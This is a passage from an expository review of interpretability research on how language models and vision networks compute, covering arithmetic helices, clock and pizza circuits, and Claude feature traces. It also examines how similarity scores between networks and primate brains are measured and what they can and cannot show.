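| Repeats every 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | ends in 5 |
| Repeats every 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The first circle fixes the last digit more reliably than the second, where neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart and a slight error would give the wrong number. Using both circles resembles the way Claude combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, and the Anthropic team considers the two accounts broadly compatible.

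To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers saved a model's activity for the first number in one sum, such as 36 + 59. They then gave the model a different sum, such as 20 + 59, and replaced its activity for the 20 with the activity for 36, rebuilt from the helix alone. If the model uses the helix, it should now favour 95.

In GPT-J, inserting the full saved activity raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. Inserting the helix, which describes each number with nine values, raised it by 7.21. A standard nine-value statistical summary of the activity raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial curve raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix for a number harmed addition about as much as removing all of the activity for that number.

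This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add, but the researchers could not find exactly how the model combines two helices into one. The helix for the answer had less effect in Llama 3.1-8B, which was the most accurate of the three models at 98.0%, so that model may use other methods as well. On three of five other numerical tasks, including division, the helix did worse than the statistical summary.

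Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the circles to decimal digits, which also repeat every 10 and every 100 numbers. Some of the similarity to human arithmetic may therefore come from the decimal system used in the models' training text.

### The clock and the pizza

Even a very simple task can be solved in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers start again after reaching a limit, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their task used 59 numbers instead of 12.

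A network with ordinary attention used the "clock" method, which adds angles. This requires multiplying the coordinates of the two numbers, which attention makes possible. When the researchers fixed the attention so it no longer depended on the input, the network learned a different method, which they named "pizza". This method places both numbers on a circle and takes the point halfway between them.

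On a clock face, the points halfway between 1 and 3 and halfway between 12 and 4 both lie towards 2. The point halfway between 6 and 10 lies towards 8, directly opposite. Each pair adds up to 4 on a 12-hour clock, and all three halfway points lie on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum from the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains the halfway point.

The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% of the time with three.

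This weakness also helps to tell the methods apart. If *w* is the angle between successive numbers, the two methods give a possible answer *c* these scores:

- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Only the pizza score depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the second network to one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. Other networks used several methods at once, or methods without circles.

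However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that clock and pizza networks both follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only positive number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. The networks therefore share a general procedure but differ in the details, so anyone who claims that networks converge on the same solution has to specify the level of detail.

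### Intermediate steps, planning and shared concepts

Other traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation look more like human thought. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route operated alongside a shortcut.

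Claude also planned ahead when it wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the line, although the researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for a word of their choice, and Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude does not always plan or because the method missed them.

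In a third experiment, Claude gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It used many of the same features in all three languages, with separate features selecting the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a suitable synonym in each language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude as in a smaller model. This gives some support to the progress form of the inference, if people also share concepts across languages.

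These traces rule out the idea that Claude only repeats memorised answers. They are weaker evidence that it computes as people do, because the same steps would help any system do these tasks. Any system that combines the facts "Dallas is in Texas" and "Austin is the capital of Texas" has to represent Texas in some way, and any writer who wants a sensible rhyme benefits from choosing the rhyming word early.

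### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenge the belief that better performance must mean better internal representations. They compared small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and gives its colour, so the researchers could display the response of every unit as an image.

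Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that generate an image of the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, an online system in which people repeatedly chose images they liked and an algorithm varied the networks that generated them. The other was trained by gradient descent to copy the finished image. In the Picbreeder network, units often corresponded to meaningful parts of the face, and changing one particular weight smoothly opened the mouth. The trained network was a patchwork, and changing its weights tended to distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's organisation unified and factored, because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent properties separate, and they call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled.

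In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, two of the same researchers, Lehman and Stanley (2026), tested whether the difference has practical effects. They trained both kinds of network to open the skull's mouth and close it again, 30 times, using only part of the image. The unified network kept the rest of the face intact, while the fractured network gradually spoiled it. Networks with the same output can therefore differ in how well they retain earlier learning when trained on something new.

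The unified network lost this advantage when the new picture had an X painted across one side of the skull, a change that didn't fit the network's organisation. Most of the other new pictures came from varying the unified networks, which could have favoured those networks. To check this, Lehman and Stanley had an image-editing model make one skull with a smaller nose and another with an open mouth. The unified network still forgot less, although some other edited pictures worked less well.

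It is still a hypothesis that large models are fractured in this way. Kumar and colleagues give addition as an example of a skill that a network might learn separately for each context, but Claude used the same features to add 6 and 9 in sums and in journal citations. Picbreeder's users favoured networks whose variations looked meaningful, so its results may not show what other kinds of training can achieve.

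### Orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also make excellent predictions without learning the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

The researchers tested what the network had learned by training it further on small new tasks. Under Newton's laws, a planet's future path depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had learned this should give similar answers on a new task for orbits in similar states. This network often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

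They also trained it to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. When a program searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include the distance. For a comparison model that received the true state, the search found Newton's law every time. The network may not have used the formulas found for it, since such a search returns some formula even for disorderly predictions. But they show that the network had not learned a single law that it could apply to the new task.

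Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models originally trained only to predict the next move in the board game Othello. When they then trained these models to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the models often got the pieces wrong but the set of legal next moves right.

Part of the failure on orbits came from how the network received the positions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn which tokens were close together in space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training to make the network more stable, and varied how many past positions it could use.

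| Past positions available | How well a probe could read the force (*R*²) | How well a probe could read the shape of the orbit (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

An *R*² of 1 means the probe recovered the quantity perfectly. Given two past positions, the network seemed to calculate forces, as Newton did. Given 100, it seemed to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve, as Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits have that shape. The networks given more past positions predicted more accurately, so in this case better performance was associated with the method that did not use the law of gravity.

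People can use that method too, as Kepler did. The evidence for both methods comes from probes, which show which quantities could be read from the network's activity but not which ones the network used to predict the next position.

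## What can a high similarity score between a network and a brain prove?

Researchers can't trace how a brain recognises a dog in as much detail as they traced a sum through Claude, but they can show a network and a brain the same images, record the activity each image produces in both, and calculate how similar the recordings are. Some brain recordings come from electrodes placed near neurons, usually in monkeys, and others from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood flow in small blocks of human brain tissue called voxels. Many studies focus on the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects.

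### Fitting a linear mapping

A network's units and a brain's neurons do not come in matching pairs. Researchers therefore predict each neuron from many units at once:

predicted response = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

The values *a* are the activities of the units in one layer for a particular image. The constant *b* and the weights *w* stay the same for every image. The method has three steps:

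1. Choose the weights that best predict the neuron's responses to most of the images. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, because a layer often has more units than there are images, and without a penalty some set of weights would then fit almost any responses.
2. Use those weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images.
3. Compare the predictions with the recorded responses, and repeat for the other neurons.

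The resulting score is called neural predictivity. In the version of Brain-Score that *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes, researchers fit the weights on 90% of the images and test them on the other 10%. They repeat this ten times. The score for a brain area is the median correlation across its neurons.

Weights fitted to brain data can combine a network's units into a response that no single unit has. Some areas of the human brain respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and some network units are selective in a similar way. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* reports that these units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the responses of those brain areas.

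### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with a brain without matching units to neurons. For every pair of images, researchers measure how different the resulting patterns of activity are, often as 1 minus their correlation. They do this separately for the network and the brain, then correlate the two tables of distances. A high score means that images that produce similar activity in the network also tend to produce similar activity in the brain.

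A test with four photographs, two of dogs on grass and two of cars on a road, shows the weakness of this method. One system responds only to the object and another only to the ground. The distance between two photographs is 0 if a system responds to them in the same way and 1 otherwise. Both systems therefore produce the same distances, even though they respond to different features.

| Pair of photographs | Object system | Ground system |
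|---|---|---|
| The two dogs | 0 | 0 |
| The two cars | 0 | 0 |
| Any dog and any car (four pairs) | 1 | 1 |

The tables are identical, so their correlation is 1, even though the systems use entirely different features. Now suppose the researchers photograph one dog and one car, each once on grass and once on a road.

| Pair of photographs | Object system | Ground system |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass, dog on road | 0 | 1 |
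| Car on grass, car on road | 0 | 1 |
| Dog on grass, car on grass | 1 | 0 |
| Dog on road, car on road | 1 | 0 |
| Dog on grass, car on road | 1 | 1 |
| Dog on road, car on grass | 1 | 1 |

The correlation falls to −0.5. It is negative because no two of these photographs share both object and ground. With two photographs of dogs and two of cars on each ground, it would be about −0.17.

A linear mapping has the same problem. Suppose a neuron's response is 10 to dogs and 2 to cars, and a network unit's activation *a* is 1 for grass and 0 for road. On the first set of photographs, the formula 2 + 8*a* predicts the neuron's response perfectly. Like any shortcut, it also works on new photographs of the same kind. On the second set, its predictions don't correlate with the neuron's responses.

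Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in real networks in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and another on copies with one added pixel, a shortcut whose position indicated the class. The second network relied entirely on the pixel. They placed the pixels so that classes far apart in the first network's activity also had pixels far apart in the image. The RSA score between the two networks on images with the pixel was nearly as high as the score between two normally trained networks. Other arrangements of the pixels gave much lower scores.

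They then repeated the experiment with recordings from monkey IT, using a small patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' table of distances as well as a network trained normally on photographs did.

Dujmović and colleagues chose the positions deliberately, and such a close match is unlikely to arise by accident. But weaker matches may be common. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane, so a system that used only shape and one that used only colour could produce similar tables.

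Low scores can also mislead. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks trained to compute known features. The networks' RSA scores did not reliably reflect which features they shared, because some features accounted for more of a network's activity than others.

### The dispute over prediction

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) objected that brain benchmarks mostly use photographs in which many features vary together, so a good prediction does not show which features produced it. They also argued that deep networks account for almost none of the results of psychology experiments that test hypotheses about vision by changing one feature while holding others fixed. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes their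 complaint as a lack of severe testing, because researchers have inferred that networks mimic human cognition without running a test that would have exposed the claim if it were false.

The journal published replies alongside the article. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues objected that the critics had offered no better model, and proposed adding more comparisons with people to shared benchmarks such as Brain-Score. Golan, Taylor and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, so the failure of particular networks does not refute the approach. They added that a network, unlike most psychological theories, makes a prediction for any image. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues agreed that deep networks would be important in modelling vision but still disputed how to evaluate them.

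The replies make a good case for building models of vision from deep networks, but they do not resolve the objection to similarity scores. A network can make a prediction for any image, but this helps only if researchers choose images for which rival hypotheses make different predictions.

### Does the best-fitting network have to be the right one?

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting* that nine quite different network designs could all account well for activity in human inferior temporal (IT) cortex. If fitting makes different networks look equally good, the network with the highest score may not be the one most like the brain.

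Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this in a case where they knew the right answer. In their task, people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. For each of 20 networks, they fitted a linear transformation to about 4.5 million human choices, then used the fitted network to simulate new choices with as much random variation as people show. They then fitted all 20 networks to the simulated choices and checked whether the one that had produced them predicted them best.

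With a few thousand simulated choices, the method found the right network less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for picking at random. It was right less than half the time with 100,000 choices, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. The method often chose one version of CLIP when another network had produced the data. Restricting the fitting made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's choices.

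These figures apply to choices, and Avitan and Golan caution that the problem could be more or less severe for brain recordings. Their test was easier than a real comparison in one respect, because the candidates always included the correct model, while no network in a real study is an exact model of the brain.

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, found a related problem in fMRI recordings from eight people who viewed the same 515 photographs. A brain area's response is a pattern across many voxels, and these patterns vary along several independent dimensions, so two networks can predict the responses equally well on average while capturing different dimensions. The researchers identified the dimensions that recurred when a person saw the same photographs again, then measured how much of these dimensions each network's predictions captured.

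In 29 comparisons, an untrained network with random weights, which cannot recognise anything, had almost the same prediction accuracy as its trained version. In 23 of them, the two networks differed in the dimensions they captured, and the difference was larger than in 90% of similarly matched pairs of human brains. The trained network usually captured more dimensions. The recordings covered early and middle visual areas, so these results may not extend to inferior temporal cortex (IT).

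### Predicting the network from the brain

Researchers usually use the network's units to predict the brain's responses, so features that the network has and the brain lacks don't lower the score. Suppose a network has one unit that responds to animals and one that responds to the ground, while the neurons in a brain area respond only to animals. Even on photographs in which animals and ground vary independently, the network predicts every neuron perfectly, although the neurons can predict only the animal unit.

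In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used recordings from monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex to test how well network units predict neurons and how well neurons predict network units. The test images were 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object against varied backgrounds, and another 300 in styles such as drawings and outlines (York University, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026). Networks that explained about 50% of the variation in the neurons often contained units that could not be predicted from the neurons. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions.

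The electrodes sampled only a small part of IT, so an unpredictable unit might have a counterpart among unrecorded neurons. But the comparison between monkeys also relied on small samples and showed no such imbalance, so limited sampling is less likely to be the whole explanation. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) found that the units best predicted from IT activity were also better than the others at predicting how accurately people and monkeys told objects apart. The unpredictable units therefore seem to contribute less to the behaviour that networks share with primates.

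Training can narrow the gap. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) added a penalty that concentrated a network's activity in fewer dimensions. The reverse score, the share of variation in the network's units that monkey IT could explain, rose from 12% to 29%, while the network became somewhat worse at predicting the neurons. A higher reverse score doesn't prove that the network's procedure is more brain-like either, because the score can rise when the network has less activity to explain.

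The flexibility of the mapping between network and brain matters in both directions. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes finding the kind of mapping that predicts one animal's responses from another's, then using the same kind to predict brain responses from the network and network responses from the brain.

### Patterns across brain regions

A network that matches one brain area can also match all the others. Features become more complex from the first visual area of the cortex, V1, to later areas, so a good model of V1 should fit the later areas less well. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) used this expectation to test 47 networks against fMRI recordings from ten people who had watched three-second video clips.

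Suppose one person's V1 has similarity scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 with an early, a middle and a late area in another person's brain. A network layer scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 with the same areas. The layer matches the early area as well as the person's V1 does, but the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.

The best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost all areas, as measured by the ordinary linear-mapping score. That standard is fairly lenient because fMRI recordings from one person are noisy. The average of the other nine people's recordings predicted the activity substantially better. Several very different networks also had nearly the same scores in most areas.

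The patterns across brain areas were highly consistent from person to person, and every network fell short of that consistency. V-JEPA 2, a family of networks trained on video without labels, had the highest ordinary scores but matched the patterns of most areas poorly. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a network may be a good tool for predicting brain activity without being a good model of how the brain works. Their main version of the test is still based on RSA, so features that vary together in the clips could affect it too.

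### Do changes in the image have matching effects?

*Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) tests whether a change between images, such as from an object to an animal, has corresponding effects in a brain and a network. One can estimate the change's effect on network activity directly, or estimate its effect on brain activity and translate the result into network activity. If both systems treat the change in the same way, the two estimates should agree. The score is the mismatch between them divided by the mismatch after shuffling the image pairs, so 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance.

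Kamitani first tried this on an artificial brain that represented five properties of an object: horizontal position, vertical position, size, angle and colour.

| Properties the network kept | RSA score | Mismatch for position | Mismatch for size, angle and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Position only | 0.57 | 0.02 | about 0.57 |
| Size, angle and colour only | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
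| None | 0.00 | 0.58 | about 0.58 |

The second and third networks have no property in common, yet both have fairly high RSA scores. Unlike the RSA scores, the mismatch scores show what is missing.

When fMRI recordings from five people were compared with three real networks, the average mismatch was lowest, at 0.39, for the difference between living and non-living things. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.72 for five other properties, including brightness and real-world size. Brightness matched best between early brain areas and earlier network layers, while the living/non-living difference matched best between late brain areas and deeper layers. The higher figures are hard to interpret because, in the artificial test, even a network that had kept nothing scored about 0.58 instead of 1. The photographs also differed in many ways at once, so the changes had to be estimated statistically. Kamitani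 says sharper tests will need recordings made while experimenters control the changes.

### Images that make models disagree

The image of the dog on the road distinguishes the object system from the ground system because they classify it differently. Researchers can search for such images systematically, as Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute explains using handwritten digits. People and most models classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, so these images cannot show which model is most like a person. Researchers therefore create an image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and ask people what they see. Because the models disagree, at least one of them must differ from people's answer.

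In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) compared models with people's judgements of handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. Models that had learned what the images in each class look like predicted those judgements better than networks trained only to assign labels. None of the models fully explained the judgements.

This is a harder test than prediction on ordinary photographs, where a model can do well by using a feature that merely accompanies the one people use. Its main limit is that it rules out such a shortcut only if another model in the comparison distinguishes the two features. If every model recognized dogs by the ground they stood on, images designed to make the models disagree might never show a dog on a road, and the test could miss the shared shortcut. The same approach could work for brain recordings if researchers first fitted the mappings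 and then chose images for which the fitted networks predicted different responses.

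## Do more accurate networks resemble human and monkey vision more closely?

Changes in similarity scores can test whether networks become more brain-like as they become more accurate, although a high score does not prove that a network works like a brain. If accuracy does bring networks closer to brains, more accurate networks should usually predict brain activity better, and for several years they did.

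### Accuracy and monkey neurons

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings from 168 sites in monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT). The monkeys saw 5,760 images of computer-drawn objects from eight categories, such as cars and faces. The objects varied greatly in position, size and angle, and the random backgrounds gave no clue to the category.

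The researchers tested thousands of small convolutional networks on the same images. Each had one to three layers and random filters, and the networks differed in 57 settings, such as how many units fed into each layer. Accuracy correlated with neural predictivity at 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings. Among 2,043 networks from a search for high accuracy, the correlation was 0.78, although the search used no brain data. The most accurate networks predicted the neurons as well as networks from a separate search for neural predictivity.

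A larger network, which matched human accuracy, predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation in the neurons' responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Yamins and colleagues found that it also predicted the responses better than an imaginary observer that always knew the right category, so its fit came from more than category information. However, the correlation between accuracy and fit to the neurons applied only within one family of designs, which the researchers had chosen for its resemblance to the visual system.

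### Brain-Score and the 70% mark

*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) introduced an ongoing ranking of networks by how closely they resemble human and monkey vision, to which anyone can submit a network. More accurate networks generally scored higher, but the correlation weakened once accuracy on ImageNet reached 70%. Some small networks scored higher than many of the most accurate ones.

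By 2025, Linsley and colleagues found that the correlation between networks' accuracy and their ability to predict neural responses had reversed. On Brain-Score's recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the best networks predicted responses better as their accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained about half of the variation in those responses. Above that level, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well.

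Developers submit networks to Brain-Score under pseudonyms, often without details of the training. Linsley and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with hundreds of networks from a public library, all with final training on ImageNet. On the relabelled version of ImageNet, 111 networks (30%) matched people's accuracy and four, all from a family called EVA, exceeded it. Neural predictivity rose with accuracy up to a network called TResNet and then declined. EVA-02 (2023) was more accurate than people but matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 (2019). The researchers found similar reversals with the original ImageNet labels and with harder versions of the test.

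This second comparison used recordings that Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) had earlier used to test 135 networks in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*. Two monkeys each saw 14 photographs, which were shifted between presentations so that the neurons responded to a different part of the picture each time. This produced a map of which parts of each photograph drove the neurons. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces. In some of the most accurate networks, the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background instead.

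Fourteen photographs per monkey is a very small sample, and the neurons came from areas that respond especially to faces, which are not an ImageNet category. The 2023 study found the same decline in three sets of Brain-Score recordings from neurons that respond to objects, so the choice of neurons probably doesn't fully explain the decline.

### The parts of a picture that people mark

The third comparison in the 2025 paper used people instead of monkeys. In an online game called ClickMe, players teach a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the most useful parts of a photograph. Different players highlighted similar parts, and these helped people recognise the object more than parts that merely stood out.

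Linsley and colleagues compared these human maps with attribution maps, which show how much small changes to each pixel affect a network's output. The correlation between the two at first rose with accuracy and peaked with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps. It then dropped sharply among more accurate networks, some of which used background textures or even watermarks.

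This evidence tells us about features more directly than a neural score does, but it has two weaknesses. Players mark what they believe is useful, which may differ from what their visual systems use. Adversarial training also directly changes how a network responds to small pixel changes, so it could improve the attribution map without an equal change in the features the network uses on ordinary photographs.

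### How firm are the turning points?

Linsley and colleagues drew their trend lines only through the networks with the best scores at each level of accuracy. Each turning point is the network where a rising line meets a falling one. The researchers do not describe a statistical procedure for choosing that network, or a test of whether a flat line would fit the later networks as well as a falling one.

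A line that starts at the highest-scoring network can exaggerate a decline. Suppose that every network above 70% accuracy has a true score of 0.5, and that measurement error moves each score slightly up or down. One network will score highest by luck. Every more accurate network will score lower, so a line that starts at the lucky network will slope downwards even though the true scores are equal.

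The researchers also split the networks at each turning point and looked for factors that explained the differences in their scores. Among the less accurate networks, neural predictivity was related to accuracy and to the amount of training data. Among the more accurate ones, it was not related to the number of layers or weights, the variety of the training data or the type of design. This is good evidence that the earlier ways of improving neural predictivity had stopped working, but weaker evidence that it was getting worse. The comparison of EVA-02 with MobileNetV3 also shows a lack of progress over four years rather than a decline.

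### A plateau in a controlled experiment

Published networks differ in many ways, so it is hard to know why one fits the brain better than another. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the design, the size and the number of training images. They compared the networks with recordings from four areas of monkey visual cortex (V1, V2, V4 and IT) and with the pattern of primates' mistakes on 240 images.

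They then fitted curves to the scores, where 1 is the highest possible score and *C* is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations:

- neural score = 0.48 − 0.55*C*^(−0.16)
- behavioural score = 1 − 1.4*C*^(−0.06)

The table gives the scores that these formulas predict.

| Operations in training | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
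| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²² | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Each row represents 1,000 times as much computation as the one above. The neural score rises by 0.12 with the first increase but by only 0.04 with the second, and it cannot exceed 0.48. The behavioural score keeps rising. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

The neural plateau also appeared in networks trained without labels, so training with labels does not explain it. Adding training images helped more than enlarging the networks. Scale improved the match to higher areas such as IT more than the match to V1 and V2, where even small networks did nearly as well as large ones. The experiment supports the progress form for behaviour on this test, but suggests that the networks' representations stop becoming more brain-like well short of a full match.

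### Human recordings that show a continued rise

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found no such limit in fMRI recordings of people viewing photographs. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were more similar to one another and predicted human brain activity better. Most of the analysis used ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks. When the researchers added other designs, the correlations were weaker but still statistically significant.

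Something other than accuracy may have produced the better fit. Yu and colleagues ranked 36 ConvNeXt networks by how well they predicted activity in a brain area that responds to bodies. The 13 networks trained only on the standard ImageNet collection all ranked in the bottom 15, and a large one ranked below one of the smallest. The others had first been trained on a bigger collection with many more classes. Eight of these appeared in the ranking both with and without final training on standard ImageNet, which normally raises accuracy on the ImageNet test. In all eight, the version without this final training predicted the brain area's activity better.

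In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) separated some of these factors by training versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels. They compared the models with fMRI from eight people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) from four others. MEG measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity and shows timing much more precisely than fMRI.

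Training raised the average correlation between predicted and actual fMRI responses from 0.03 to 0.09 in the largest network. The score reached half its final value after about 2% of the training, and the network came to match early visual areas before it matched the front of the brain. In a separate comparison of four network sizes, the correlation rose from 0.096 for the smallest network to 0.107 for one with about 50 times as many weights, a statistically reliable but very small difference.

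The type of image mattered too. The researchers trained three networks of the same size on 10 million images each, and the one trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain better than those trained on satellite pictures or microscope images of cells. The study supports the idea that scale and suitable training images make a network's activity more brain-like. It is only indirect evidence about accuracy, though, because the researchers varied size and training, not accuracy.

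### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Brain recordings | Networks | Result as networks improved or grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamins and colleagues | neurons in monkey IT | small convolutional networks | fit rose |
| Linsley and colleagues (2025) | neurons in monkey IT | hundreds of published networks | fit rose, then fell |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | neurons in four monkey areas | more than 600 trained for the study | fit rose, then levelled off |
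| Yu and colleagues | human fMRI | mainly ConvNeXt | fit rose |
| Raugel and colleagues (2025) | human fMRI and MEG | versions of DINOv3 | fit rose |

The limit appears in the monkey studies and not in the human ones, but these studies also differ in recording method. An fMRI voxel combines the activity of a great many neurons, so a network could match the voxel without matching the individual cells. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) compared versions of one small network with human fMRI and macaque recordings. The human and macaque results were similar for early visual areas, but the versions ranked differently in higher areas. A trend found in monkey IT therefore may not hold for human fMRI, though this comparison also can't separate the effect of species from that of recording method.

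Human fMRI may also be too easy a test for the best networks. In the study by Höfling and colleagues, these networks already did as well as another person's brain, so it is hard to tell from this test whether newer ones are better or worse.

Linsley and colleagues found a decline where Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau. Species and recording method cannot explain the difference, because both studies used the same set of IT recordings from Brain-Score. However, Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own networks in similar ways, while Linsley and colleagues tested published networks, including many trained on huge collections from the internet.

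Final training on ImageNet might account for part of the decline. All the networks from the public library had received it, and in the ConvNeXt ranking it was associated with a worse fit to the brain. But Linsley and colleagues used the layer of each network that best matched the neurons, and final training may have changed that layer less than it changed the last layer. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the same networks with monkey neurons before and after final training.

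The choice of brain area also matters. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that networks trained with labels matched V1 only modestly better than networks with random weights, and that hand-designed filters matched it much better than both. An average that includes V1 will therefore rise less than a score for IT alone.

In higher human visual areas, a better fit may reflect knowledge of what is in the picture. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of photographs to language models trained only on text. The models' activity predicted responses in areas selective for faces, bodies and places almost as well as vision networks did from the photographs themselves. Networks that have learned more classes may likewise predict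 the body area in the ConvNeXt ranking better because they distinguish more kinds of content, even if they extract that content from the image differently from people.

### Learning signals

Networks learn by backpropagation, which works back through the layers from the error in the output to calculate how each weight should change. The signals it sends back are called gradients. If the brain learns in a similar way, activity resembling these gradients should appear after the first response to an image and travel from higher visual areas to earlier ones.

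Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, looked for this pattern with fMRI and MEG. They first confirmed that ordinary activity in DINOv3 followed the brain's hierarchy. Early layers best predicted areas near V1 and deeper layers areas further away, with a correlation of 0.35 between depth and distance. Early layers also matched earlier brain responses.

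The correlation with distance was −0.27 for the gradients, so the order was, if anything, reversed. The gradients of all the layers matched brain activity best at the same moment, instead of one after another. Combining eight vision networks produced similar patterns.

The gradients predicted some brain activity that the ordinary signals did not predict, mainly in later visual areas, so the brain may use learning signals that partly resemble gradients. The people were looking at pictures without being taught to classify them, so any learning signals may have been weak. Still, the results suggest that a network's responses can resemble the brain's without the network learning as the brain does. Two systems that learn differently could still recognise a dog by the same steps.

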